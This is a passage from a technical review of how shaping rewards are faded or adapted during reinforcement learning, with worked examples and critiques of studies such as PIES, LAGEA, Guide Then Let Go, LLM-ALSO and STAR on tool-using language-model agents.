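where π_ref(x) is its probability under the reference model and R(x) is its reward. In the checkpoint example, walking to the goal is worth 0.9, and looping is worth nothing once the weight is zero. Suppose β is 0.2 and the original model walks to the goal in 5% of attempts. The best policy then does so in 83% of attempts. If the designer instead takes the reference copy partway through training, from a model that finishes only 0.1% of the time, the best policy finishes just 8% of the time. The shaping reward has gone, but the penalty now preserves the habit it created.

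A penalty for moving away from the original model can also help. When the process reward has a weight of 1, looping earns 1.42 and finishing earns 0.90, so without a penalty the best policy never finishes. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.2, the best policy still finishes in about 0.4% of attempts, which gives the agent a few successes to learn from later.

### Whether the agent can leave the policy it has reached

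In the checkpoint example, a linear schedule from 1 to 0 takes the weight below the threshold of 0.63 after 37% of training. From then on, walking to the goal is the best policy. But an agent that always loops never reaches the goal, so it has no experience of anything better than looping.

The agent's chance of finding the goal depends on how random its behaviour still is. Suppose an attempt lasts 20 steps, which allows ten trips away from the checkpoint. The agent takes each of the two steps towards the goal with the same small probability, and otherwise keeps looping.

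| Probability of each step towards the goal | Attempts that reach the goal | Groups of eight with a signal at zero weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 55% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.008% |

Training tends to remove this randomness. As long as looping earns more than the alternatives, updates make them rarer. The agent needs two unusual steps in a row to succeed, so if each becomes ten times less likely, success becomes about a hundred times less likely.

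Under GRPO, removing the bonus does not by itself discourage looping. Once the weight is zero, a group of eight looping rollouts gives no signal, so the policy doesn't change. Recovery can be quick once one rollout reaches the goal, but that first success is hard to get. A designer can make it more likely by keeping some randomness in the policy until after the weight has fallen, or by starting some attempts one step from the goal.

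Algorithms with stronger guarantees also depend on exploration. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) lists the conditions under which Q-learning finds the best values. The rewards must be bounded, the learning rate and exploration must shrink to zero, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. No real run meets the last condition, and an agent that stops exploring while the guidance is still misleading falls far short of it.

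Devlin and Kudenko also give an example in which guidance changes the policies agents end up with without changing the goal. Two agents play a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 5, and a risky one. On the risky branch, they earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Both the safe branch and successful coordination are equilibria, meaning neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Without shaping, the agents learned the better equilibrium in fewer than 10% of cases. With random potential-based rewards, which provably leave the equilibria unchanged, they learned it more often.

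Even random rewards happened to help here, because they changed how the agents explored. But the result depended on the path of training as well as the objective, so a different shaping reward could push agents towards the worse outcome. A single agent can get stuck in a similar way if its algorithm makes only small changes to its policy.

### Whether enough training remains

An agent can have less time to recover than the nominal schedule implies. For an agent that reaches the goal on only 20% of its walks, the threshold is about 0.13 instead of 0.63, and a linear schedule reaches it after 87% of training. An agent that has practised looping instead of walking may well be this unskilled, and would then have less time to recover despite needing more.

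Ending the guidance earlier leaves more time to train on the task reward alone, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are very rare. The shaping reward was an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Its weight fell linearly from 1 to zero over the first half of training, so the agents received only the task reward in the second half.

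The agents' scores, averaged over 20 runs, were good at first but fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. They ended below the scores of agents that kept the full bonus throughout, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

These agents had a fairly good policy and lost it when the bonus ended. The three premises concern an agent's ability to abandon bad habits and presuppose that it will keep good ones. A very rare task reward may provide too little signal to maintain what the agent has learned.

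Forbes and colleagues proposed ADOPS, a correction that leaves useful guidance in place. It keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. If an action looks worse than the current policy on the task reward, ADOPS lowers the action's bonus just enough to stop the agent from preferring it. If an action looks at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that it doesn't discourage the agent from choosing that action.

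One variant phased in the correction as the value estimates improved, and it outperformed both the fading bonus and the constant one. The guarantee behind ADOPS assumes accurate value estimates and a learner that settles only on policies that no small change would improve. But the experiment shows that a designer can protect the task reward without removing the guidance.

### Changing the weight on a potential

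Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged at any fixed weight, so it seems to avoid these problems, but a weight that changes during an attempt can break this guarantee. Let wₖ be the weight at step k, and suppose the shaping reward at that step is wₖ[γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)].

The potential of each intermediate state sₖ enters the return twice. When the agent arrives, it adds γᵏwₖ₋₁Φ(sₖ), and when the agent leaves, it subtracts γᵏwₖΦ(sₖ). With a constant weight these two terms cancel. With a changing weight and zero potential at the end of the attempt, the discounted total is

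−w₀Φ(s₀) + Σ γᵏ(wₖ₋₁ − wₖ)Φ(sₖ)

where the sum runs over the intermediate states. The first term depends only on the starting state, but the sum depends on the agent's actions. When the weight is falling, the sum pays the agent for spending time in states with a high potential.

The size of this residue depends on how much the weight falls within one attempt. If the weight falls evenly from 1 to 0 over a million steps, the residue in a 40-step attempt with potentials between 0 and 1 is below 0.00004. The residue can be much larger if the weight depends on the turn number and falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the first ten turns of every attempt. Without discounting, an agent that reaches a state with a potential of 0.8 on turn 2 and waits there through turn 10 then collects 0.72 from the residue, compared with 0.08 from that state if it finishes on the next turn. It can still earn the full task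 reward after waiting, so the best policy is now to wait before finishing.

If the weight changes only between attempts, every difference wₖ₋₁ − wₖ within an attempt is zero and there is no residue. This is the normal case when a designer collects a batch of complete rollouts, updates the policy and then lowers the weight. For a weight that must change within an attempt, the correct shaping reward is

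γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s)

Each state's potential now has the same weight on arrival as on departure, so the two terms cancel again, leaving only −w₀Φ(s₀). Bahrpeyma points out that none of the schedule-based methods in his review uses this pairing.

The pairing is a special case of a more general theorem by Devlin and Kudenko. They allow the potential itself to change over time and define the shaping reward as

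F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in state s and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. By the same cancellation, the shaping rewards add up to minus the potential of the first state at the time the agent was there. The best policy therefore stays the same even if the potential never settles.

They tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 attempts each, agents in both versions learned the shortest route, but more slowly than agents without shaping.

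The policy-invariance theorem for reward shaping applies only to rewards in potential form. Ordinary bonuses distort the original goal. Lowering their weight removes that distortion, and whether the agent returns to the original goal depends on the three premises.

### Value estimates and stored rewards that lag behind

The agent can keep learning from the shaping reward for some time after the weight reaches zero. One reason is that many algorithms use a value estimate, called a critic, which reflects past rewards until new experience corrects it.

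Suppose a Q-learning agent in the checkpoint example loops at a weight of 1, and the designer then switches the weight to zero. The agent's estimate for looping starts at 1.42 and, with a learning rate of 0.1, takes about 50 laps to fall below 0.9, the value of walking to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate starts at about 15 and takes roughly 2,600 laps to fall below the value of walking. If the agent has never tried the last step to the goal, its estimate for that step may still be zero. In that case, the agent won't switch without exploring, because its estimate for looping approaches zero but stays positive.

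Lowering the weight on a potential can also temporarily strengthen an agent's preference for its usual actions. Shaping with a potential of 0.8 and a weight of 1 lowers the value of every action in a state by 0.8. When the weight drops to zero, all these values should rise by 0.8, but the agent corrects only the estimates for actions it takes. The estimate for its usual action soon rises, while the estimates for the others remain 0.8 too low.

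A designer can reduce this lag by estimating the value of each part of the reward separately. For any fixed policy, the value under R + wF equals the value under R plus w times the value under F, so a change in w updates the combined estimate immediately. The separate estimates still lag when the policy changes.

Stored rewards cause a similar delay. Some algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Suppose the buffer holds every step of the run, each with the shaped reward calculated when the step was taken. Under a linear schedule, the average weight in the buffer is still 0.5 when the current weight reaches zero. If the laps are spread evenly through the run, the average falls below the threshold of 0.63 after 74% of training instead of 37%.

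The simplest remedy for an ordinary bonus is to store R and F separately and combine them using the current weight during training. For a potential that changes, Bahrpeyma warns that updating the next state's potential while keeping the current state's old one breaks the cancellation. Recalculating both gives a valid potential-based reward, but it is not the one the agent originally received, and the critic's target changes whenever the potential does. Storing both original potentials preserves the original reward but mixes rewards from different stages of training. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which choice works best.

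GRPO largely avoids these delays because it has no critic and normally trains on fresh rollouts. PPO also uses fresh rollouts, but its critic's value estimates can still reflect an earlier weight.

### Fading advice instead of reward

Keeping the guidance out of the value estimates also avoids distorting them. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) does this with policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which lets a designer reward any actions they think are good without expressing the advice as a potential.

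PIES replaces an earlier method, dynamic potential-based advice, which tried to turn arbitrary advice into a safe potential. The earlier method learns a potential Φ for each action in each state, using the negative of the advice as its reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

where A is the advice. Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The shaping reward therefore ends up equal to the original advice, including any distortion in it.

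The supposed guarantee came from a mistake about how to choose actions. This potential depends on the action, so it changes the values of different actions by different amounts, and the agent has to add Φ back before comparing them. The earlier method added back the initial Φ, which was zero, so it made no correction. Behboudian and colleagues proved that the agent needs to add the current Φ.

In a test on a grid of four squares, misleading advice rewarded moves away from the goal, and agents using the earlier method never settled on the best policy. Raising the initial rate of random actions from 10% to 30% or 50% did not help, because exploration can't correct a wrong objective. Agents using the corrected method did find the best policy. But when the advice was good, they learned more slowly than agents with no advice, because adding back Φ removed the guidance and could discourage the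 recommended actions.

PIES separates the two kinds of learning:

1. The agent learns action values Q from the task reward alone.
2. It learns Φ separately from the negative of the advice.
3. When it isn't exploring at random, it chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).
4. After each attempt, it lowers ξ by 1/C, so that a weight that starts at 1 reaches zero after about C attempts.

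The minus sign in the third step makes recommended actions more attractive. When ξ reaches zero, the agent chooses by Q alone, and Q has never included the advice as a reward. The first premise therefore holds exactly. But the advice still affects what the agent experiences, so it can leave parts of the task unexplored.

With PIES, agents in the four-square grid found the best policy despite the misleading advice. Good advice also sped up learning in Cart Pole and in a 20-by-20 grid, where it favoured moving right or down towards the goal.

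Behboudian and colleagues chose C, which sets how long the advice takes to fade, separately for each kind of advice. In the four-square grid, the best setting faded misleading advice over 5 attempts and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make this choice in advance. PIES guarantees that the influence of bad advice will end, but how much harm it does before then depends on the schedule. Forbes and colleagues adapted the fading bonus in their Montezuma's Revenge experiment from PIES, but they applied the weight to the reward instead of the action choice, so their experiment tests ordinary annealing more directly than it tests PIES.

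### Trading bias for a shorter horizon

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, fade the guidance while gradually extending how far ahead the agent looks. The designer supplies a heuristic h, which is a guess at the best achievable value of each state. The agent then trains with the reward and discount factor

r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and λγ

When λ is 0, the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic h for everything after that. When λ is 1, the heuristic disappears and the agent faces the original task with the original discount factor. So 1 − λ acts as a shaping weight, and raising λ anneals it.

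Cheng and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall from the best possible return is the sum of two parts. The *regret* comes from solving the modified task imperfectly, and is easier to reduce when the horizon is short. The *bias* comes from solving the modified task instead of the original one. If h is within ε of the true values, apart from a constant added to every state, the bias is at most

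[(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)]² × ε

The table applies this formula with γ = 0.99. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − λγ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to consider. At λ = 1 the formula gives ε, but the true bias is zero because the agent is then solving the original task.

| λ | Effective horizon | Upper limit on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 10,000ε |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 2,550ε |
| 0.95 | 17 steps | 35ε |
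| 1 | 100 steps | 0 |

These are worst-case limits, and a rough heuristic can do much better if it ranks states correctly. In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues used the values of a random policy as the heuristic. This policy earned less from the starting state than a short-sighted alternative, but its values followed the same trend as those of the best policy, and the agent found the best policy at λ = 0.5. When the heuristic used the short-sighted policy's values instead, the agent did not find the best policy at λ = 0.5, although it was guaranteed to as λ approached 1.

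They tested the method on simulated robots, with 30 runs per setting. In a reaching task with a sparse reward, they based the heuristic on the distance to the target. The guided agent soon reached the best performance, while agents with the task reward alone or with potential-based shaping struggled. In four tasks with dense rewards, a heuristic learned from earlier data also sped up learning, though only slightly for one robot. Another robot may have settled on a worse policy than it would have found without the heuristic. Their implementation stores the original rewards and recalculates the modified ones with the current λ, so outdated rewards in the buffer cannot explain a worse final policy.

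The best schedule for Hopper, a one-legged robot, kept λ close to 0.95 throughout training. When Cheng and colleagues held λ constant at different values, raising it above 0.98 lowered performance. The original task is guaranteed to be recovered only if λ reaches 1, but within this training budget the agent did better on the original task when the guidance never disappeared. The bias that remained at 0.95 hurt performance less than the extra difficulty of learning over a longer horizon.

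## Schedules that follow the agent's progress

The number of training steps is not a reliable measure of an agent's competence, because agents learn different tasks at different speeds. In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that took 52 updates to catch up with a smaller, already trained model on household tasks, but only 29 on online shopping. A fixed schedule that ended the guidance at update 40 would have been too early for the household tasks and too late for online shopping.

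An adaptive schedule replaces the clock with a feedback loop. The training program measures how well the agent is doing, calculates a new shaping weight, trains with that weight and measures again. A simple rule is

w = w₀(1 − s̄)

where s̄ is the agent's recent success rate. An agent that succeeds in 20% of recent attempts trains with 80% of the starting weight, whether it reaches that level at step 50 or step 500.

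The success rate in a single batch is noisy, so designers usually smooth it. A common method keeps 90% of the old estimate and adds 10% of the newest result. If the true success rate jumped from 0 to 100%, this estimate would take 7 updates to pass 50% and 22 to pass 90%. Heavier smoothing makes the weight steadier but slower to respond.

### Less guidance as success grows

Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, use a loop of this kind to train simulated robot arms:

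1. After each attempt, a vision-language model looks at a sample of frames and fills in a form with the outcome, the main error (such as approaching a button from the side) and a suggested fix.
2. Trained networks convert the camera images, the instruction and this feedback into vectors, so that the program can measure how similar they are.
3. Each step earns a dense reward F when the scene becomes more similar to the goal and to the feedback. The feedback part counts most around the moments that seem to have decided the attempt.
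4. The program sets the weight on F from the agent's recent progress.

The weight follows the rule

P = max(s̄, q²)

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min)(1 − P)

where s̄ is the smoothed success rate and q is the share of steps in the training batch that moved towards the goal. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, the weight is 0.9 when P is 0, 0.5 when P is 0.5 and 0.1 when P is 1.

The second measure, q, can lower the weight before the agent ever succeeds. If 80% of steps move towards the goal but every attempt fails just short of it, P is 0.64 and the weight falls to about 0.39. The agent loses guidance because it has learned to collect the dense reward, even though it may still need help with the last step.

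The task reward R is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and the program adds the weighted guidance wF only where R is −1. Even with this addition, a failing step always earns less than zero, because the weight w stays below 1 and the paper gives F a range of −1 to 1. Since successful steps receive no guidance, a minimum weight above zero does not affect their reward.

The table shows average success rates. FuRL is an earlier method that also rewards similarity to the goal but gives no feedback on errors.

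| Tasks | Task reward only | FuRL | LAGEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Meta-World tasks, fixed goals | 37.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Ten Meta-World tasks, random goals | 49.8% | 64.6% | 70.4% |
| Four Fetch tasks | 34.2% | 44.2% | 51.7% |

The gains over FuRL are 4.0, 5.8 and 7.5 percentage points. The abstract's figures of 5.3%, 9% and 17% are relative increases. With fixed goals, the whole gain comes from two tasks, opening a drawer and pushing a puck.

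These comparisons test the whole system, including the written feedback. To isolate the schedule, Chowdhury and colleagues held the weight constant on six tasks, with three training runs each. Average success was 80.0%, compared with 98.9% for the full system. Both versions reached 100% on four tasks. On the fifth, pressing a button, success was 13% with the constant weight and 93% with the adaptive one. On the sixth, it was 67% with the constant weight and 100% with the adaptive one, a gap that one failed run out of three would produce. The schedule therefore seems to have mattered a lot for one task. A better constant might have narrowed the gap, and the experiment did not test a weight that decreased on a preset schedule.

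### Rewards that open in stages

A designer can also follow the agent's progress without changing any weight. Su, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization*, do this for agents that answer questions with search tools. Progressive Reward Shaping pays for well-formed tool calls first and for the quality of the answer only once the calls work. For short answers, a rollout's score has three parts:

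- It gets −1 if any tool call is unreadable, 0 if the calls are readable but the final answer is not, and 1 if both are readable.
- It gets another 0.1 for putting everything in the correct tags.
- If the first part is 1, it also gets up to 1 for an answer that overlaps with the correct one.

For long answers, a language model must also judge the answer to be factually grounded before its overlap with a reference answer counts.

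The gates apply to each rollout separately, and the reward amounts never change. The same rollout would get the same score on the first update and the last, whereas a falling weight would lower its score over time. The emphasis still shifts from procedure to the answer as the agent learns, because GRPO calculates advantages from reward differences within a group. Once every rollout in a group has readable calls, a readable answer and correct tags, they all receive the same 1.1 for procedure. Two right and two wrong answers then score 2.1, 2.1, 1.1 and 1.1, which gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the only reward were 1 or 0 for the answer. If a later rollout contains a broken call, the procedural reward immediately affects the advantages again.

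Gated rewards can still distort training. Suppose an ambitious search strategy answers 70% of questions correctly but breaks a tool call on the other 30%, scoring −0.9 each time, and averages 1.20 overall. A cautious strategy that never breaks a call but answers only 20% correctly averages 1.30, so training favours it. Constant gates leave this ranking in place, whereas gradually lowering the weight on the procedural reward would eventually reverse it.

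Su and colleagues compared the staged reward with a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. In long-answer training, about 60% of the tasks in each batch gave GRPO no signal with the simpler reward, and the staged reward greatly reduced this share. Final accuracy improved only slightly. For short answers, exact matches rose from 33.9% to 34.8% for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 38.6% to 39.0% for one with 7 billion. For long answers, the share that matched the reference rose by 0.5 and 0.7 points for two larger models, which is about two of the 334 test questions in each case.

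The exception was a test for invented facts, which the 8-billion-parameter model passed 83.9% of the time with the staged reward and 68.7% without it. All the gain came from multi-part questions, where the pass rate rose from 12% to 77%. The pass rate fell slightly on the other two kinds of question.

### Fading a teacher's signal

The smaller model in *Guide, Then Let Go* acts as a teacher. The student attempts each task itself, and the teacher then rates every token the student wrote. The rating is

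log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

which is positive if the teacher would have been more likely to write that token. The training loss combines these ratings with the usual GRPO term, and the weight on the ratings is

λ = max(1 − M_S / M_T, 0)

M_S is the student's average success rate over the previous five updates, and M_T is the teacher's average over the last five updates of its own training. If the teacher's average is 60%, the weight is 0.75 when the student's average is 15% and 0.25 when it is 45%. Once the student's average reaches 60%, the program removes the teacher permanently and continues with GRPO alone.

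The teacher's ratings are a form of fading guidance but not a shaping reward, because they are never added to the reward. They depend on the student's current probabilities as well as its actions, and the policy that best satisfies them is a copy of the teacher, however well that copy performs. Keeping the ratings separate also has a practical advantage, because the program adds the teacher's term after GRPO has normalised the task rewards. Halving λ therefore takes full effect even in groups where every rollout fails, unlike halving an ordinary shaping weight.

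Huang and colleagues based the rule on a test with eight checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter student. They trained from each checkpoint for 15 more updates, once with the teacher and once without. Guidance from the teacher raised the final success rate by 14 points when the student started 41 percentage points behind the teacher, and by 2 points when it started 10 behind. When the student started 10 points ahead, guidance lowered its final success rate by 21 points.

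In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher averaged 64.8% success on five tests. The student averaged 53.0% with GRPO alone and 39.1% when the teacher's weight stayed constant, close to the teacher's own 40.9%. A small teacher can therefore help a larger student if its influence ends early enough.

The most direct test of the adaptive schedule replaced only the rule for λ. The table gives success rates for the same student and teacher, and lists each linear schedule by the update at which λ reaches zero.

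| Schedule | Household tasks | Online shopping | Science experiments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 20 | 83.9% | 74.0% | 47.1% | 68.3% |
| Linear, 40 | 74.0% | 75.0% | 29.7% | 59.6% |
| Linear, 60 | 76.3% | 68.5% | 45.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear, 80 | 77.9% | 68.8% | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Linear, 52 / 29 / 29 | 82.6% | 65.9% | 43.2% | 63.9% |
| Full weight, then a switch after 80 | 69.8% | 65.1% | 36.7% | 57.2% |
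| Adaptive | 84.4% | 76.3% | 48.4% | 69.7% |

The adaptive schedule did best on every task, but a linear schedule that ended at update 20 came within 1.4 points on average. The linear schedules in the fifth row ended when the adaptive one had removed the teacher, but they still scored 5.8 points lower. Huang and colleagues take this gap as evidence that adjusting the weight during training matters, as well as stopping at the right time.

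The scores in the table suggest that luck could account for much of this. On online shopping, linear schedules that ended at updates 20 and 40 scored 74.0% and 75.0%, while the one that ended at 29 scored 65.9%. On science experiments, the schedule that ended at 40 scored about 15 points lower than those that ended at 20 and 60. Nothing about the timing explains these dips, so they probably reflect variation between training runs. Each score comes from testing one trained model three times, which does not capture that variation.

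The clearer benefit is that the adaptive rule performed well without a search for the right end point. The designer must first train a teacher. Even when the comparison included the computation used to train a 3-billion-parameter teacher, the adaptive method reached higher training success than GRPO for the same total computation, for example 77.1% against 64.0% on online shopping.

### Learning the shaping from its effect on the task

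*Bi-level* methods directly measure whether the shaping reward F is helping, which a high success rate does not show. An inner level trains the policy on R + wF, and an outer level adjusts the weight w to increase the task reward R that the resulting policy earns.

A single update shows the principle. Let g_R be the direction in which changing the policy would most increase the task reward, and g_F the same for the shaping reward. The inner level moves the policy by α(g_R + wg_F), where α is the learning rate. The effect of a slightly higher weight on the task reward is then approximately

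α g_R′ · g_F

where g_R′ is the task-reward direction after the move. If the two directions broadly agree, the product is positive and the outer level raises the weight. If they conflict, it lowers the weight.

The idea predates language-model agents. Bahrpeyma traces the general approach to 2010 work by Sorg and others, and describes how Yujing Hu and others applied it to shaping weights in 2020. Hu's group were concerned that people often translate their knowledge into rewards imperfectly. Their three algorithms learned to exploit helpful shaping and ignore harmful shaping, and could also turn some initially unhelpful rewards into useful ones. In 2023, Gupta and others used a method that learned the reward function itself.

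Bi-level learning takes a lot of computation because the outer level must determine how changing the weight would alter the policy that training produces. It also gets little signal when the task reward is sparse. If every rollout fails both before and after the update, which is when the agent most needs guidance, the estimate of g_R′ is zero and the outer level cannot distinguish good shaping from bad.

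*LLM-ALSO* replaces the gradient with trial runs. In this system, Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), in *LLM-ALSO*, trained teams of agents to collect food on a grid, where some items require several agents to act together. The shaping reward is the change in a potential with six components, such as exploring the map and dividing targets between agents. Twice during training, the system does the following:

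1. One language model, the critic, reads performance figures and a summary of the agents' behaviour, and diagnoses what is holding them back.
2. A second language model, the generator, proposes three new settings for the strength of the shaping and the mix of components.
3. The system trains a copy of the agents briefly with each proposal, alongside a control copy that keeps the current setting.
4. The models see the results and propose three more settings, which the system tests in the same way.
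5. A fixed rule compares task rewards and stability. It adopts a proposal only if it beats the control, and training continues from the winning copy.

In one run, the rule adopted a new setting at the first checkpoint and kept the existing one at the second, where the best proposal only roughly matched the control. The language models suggest changes but play no part in selecting which ones the system adopts. The procedure does not push the shaping towards zero, so the shaping is adaptive but not necessarily annealed.

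Wu and colleagues tested their system on five maps with two learning algorithms. It had the highest average task reward during training in nine of the ten combinations. On the largest map, with one of the algorithms, its average was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for shaping that a single language model chose at the start and 0.42 for the task reward alone. On easier maps the differences were often small.

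The search took about 11 million steps across the initial diagnosis, six early candidates and 14 trial branches. The final run took 2.05 million steps in most cases, although it reused some of the training from the search. Agents that learned from the task reward alone did not get the extra steps. The reported results also include the branches that the system selected for scoring well, and picking the best of several noisy results somewhat inflates the average.

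### How the feedback can go wrong

An adaptive schedule depends on how accurately it measures the agent's progress. In *Guide, Then Let Go*, each update uses eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. If all 128 attempts were independent and the true success rate were 50%, the average success rate over five updates would have a standard error of 2 percentage points. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which increases the error. If all eight always agreed, it would be 5.6 points. Because the program removes the teacher the first time the average reaches the target, a lucky run of easy tasks can end the guidance too soon.

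A schedule that can restore the guidance avoids this problem but may oscillate. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time with guidance and gradually slips to 20% without it. A rule that turns the guidance off above 50% success and on below it will keep alternating. A rule that adjusts the guidance gradually may instead settle at a partial weight. If this agent's long-run success rate is 0.2 + 0.4w, where w is the guidance weight, and the rule sets w = 1 − s̄, where s̄ is the average success rate, then success settles at about 43% and the weight at about 0.57, so the guidance never ends. Bahrpeyma found no general analysis of when loops that derive guidance from the learner's own estimates are stable.

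An agent can also keep earning the shaping reward by continuing to fail at the task. In the earlier checkpoint example, an agent that always loops for the bonus has a success rate of zero, so the rule w = 1 − s̄ keeps the weight at 1 and looping remains the best policy indefinitely. A linear schedule would eventually make finishing the better choice. The agent can get stuck this way without planning to, because ordinary training increases reward at the current weight.

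As a precaution, the designer can cap the weight with a limit that falls over time regardless of the agent's success, which combines an adaptive schedule with a fixed one. Another option is to limit the shaping reward so that failure never earns more than success, as the combination of rewards in LAGEA is meant to do.

If all tasks share a single weight, guidance also fades on tasks where the agent has made no progress. An agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails the rest has an average success rate of 50%, so the rule halves the guidance on all of them. Separate weights for each task would avoid this, but each would be noisier because it would be based on fewer attempts.

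Adaptive schedules also need tuning. The designer has to choose a performance measure, a smoothing period, a target and limits on the weight, instead of the step at which annealing ends. These choices may transfer between tasks better than a step count, since a success rate means roughly the same thing in a short run and a long one. The comparison with linear schedules is consistent with this advantage, but it relies on single training runs, which are too noisy to establish it.

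### Performance feedback and exact guarantees

In an August 2026 review, Bahrpeyma classified methods that change a shaping reward during training. Six adjusted it according to measured task performance, and none of the six had a proof that it leaves the best policies exactly unchanged. The methods with such a proof updated the shaping from accumulated experience, such as value estimates. Bahrpeyma also placed some methods driven by success rates in this experience-based category, so the finding about the six does not cover every schedule that follows the agent's progress.

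Bahrpeyma stresses that these patterns are "not proofs of impossibility", having selected representative papers for the review instead of searching systematically. Bahrpeyma also suggests that the gap exists because shaping rewards are chosen for improving results, which doesn't ensure that they have a form that preserves the best policy.

A designer can impose that form separately. An exact potential-based reward keeps its guarantee if its weight changes only between attempts, however the program chooses the next weight. *LLM-ALSO* comes close to this design, but its potential also depends on a record of earlier events in the attempt. Wu and colleagues do not assume that the guarantee carries over.

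## Annealing compared with constant dense rewards and outcome rewards alone

A designer can anneal a dense reward, keep it at full weight throughout training, or use only the outcome reward. Several studies have compared these options in language-model agents, and their results conflict.

### STAR and its four rewards

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest comparison, using a training pipeline called STAR. It tests agents on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches a local database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes an itinerary. The itinerary succeeds only if it follows eight common-sense rules, such as never repeating a restaurant, and meets all the user's requirements, such as a budget. Kimi K2.5 succeeds on 11.8% of requests.

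Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model. They then trained each one with GRPO, using eight rollouts per task and five passes through the same 1,000 requests, or about 155 updates. Only the reward differed:

- The dense reward adds up five scores: the share of common-sense rules followed, the share of user requirements met, a point for following all the rules, a point for meeting all the requirements, and a point for complete success.
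- The semi-sparse reward keeps only the three all-or-nothing points.
- The sparse reward keeps only the point for complete success.
- The curriculum uses the dense reward for the first two passes, the semi-sparse reward for the next two and the sparse reward for the last.

The curriculum is therefore a fixed schedule that switches abruptly after roughly 62 and 124 updates. All four rewards arrive at the end of the attempt. They can rank failed attempts, but they don't provide the turn-by-turn credit that made a large difference in Wei and colleagues' Sokoban experiment.

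The table gives success rates on 1,000 test requests.

| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Dense | Semi-sparse | Sparse | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

The curriculum performed best for the two smaller models and worst for the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance, while larger ones can learn directly from the dense reward.

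Most of the gaps are too small to support this. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from the choice of test requests, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points, probably a little less because all the agents took the same test. The curriculum beat the runner-up by 1.1 points at the smallest size and 1.7 at the middle size, both less than one standard error. At the largest size, it scored 5.8 points below the dense reward, or about 2.7 standard errors. This loss is the study's strongest evidence about the schedule, but it is only one of 18 possible comparisons between pairs of rewards.

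These standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, and Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that when the results of identical runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. Results varied less in *MLToolBench* (2026), where three outcome-only runs from the same fine-tuned model scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of 1 point. By the same formula, confirming the curriculum's 1.8-point lead over the dense reward at the smallest size would take about 5 runs per method if STAR's standard deviation is also 1 point, and about 120 if it is 5 points.

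Wu and colleagues also used success on 180 validation requests to choose which saved version of each model to test. With so few requests, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.7 points, so chance probably influenced the choice. The version chosen for the curriculum model may have been saved before the switch to the sparse reward.

The dense reward seems to have improved common-sense rule-following more than overall success. At the largest size, agents trained on it followed every common-sense rule in 87.4% of itineraries, compared with 78.3% for agents trained on the sparse reward. Their success rate was only 1.9 points higher, so most of the extra rule-following was in itineraries that failed.

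### Transfer to other tasks

Wu and colleagues then gave the same agents a Wikipedia search tool and, without further training, tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Dense | Semi-sparse | Sparse | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 11.5% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
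| 3 billion | 30.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion | 41.9% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 41.1% |

With the smallest model, the curriculum had the highest success rate in travel planning but the lowest accuracy on this test, 8.7 points below the semi-sparse reward. With the middle-sized model, it was the best of the four rewards on both tests. Choosing a reward by its travel-planning score could therefore produce an agent that does worse on other tasks.

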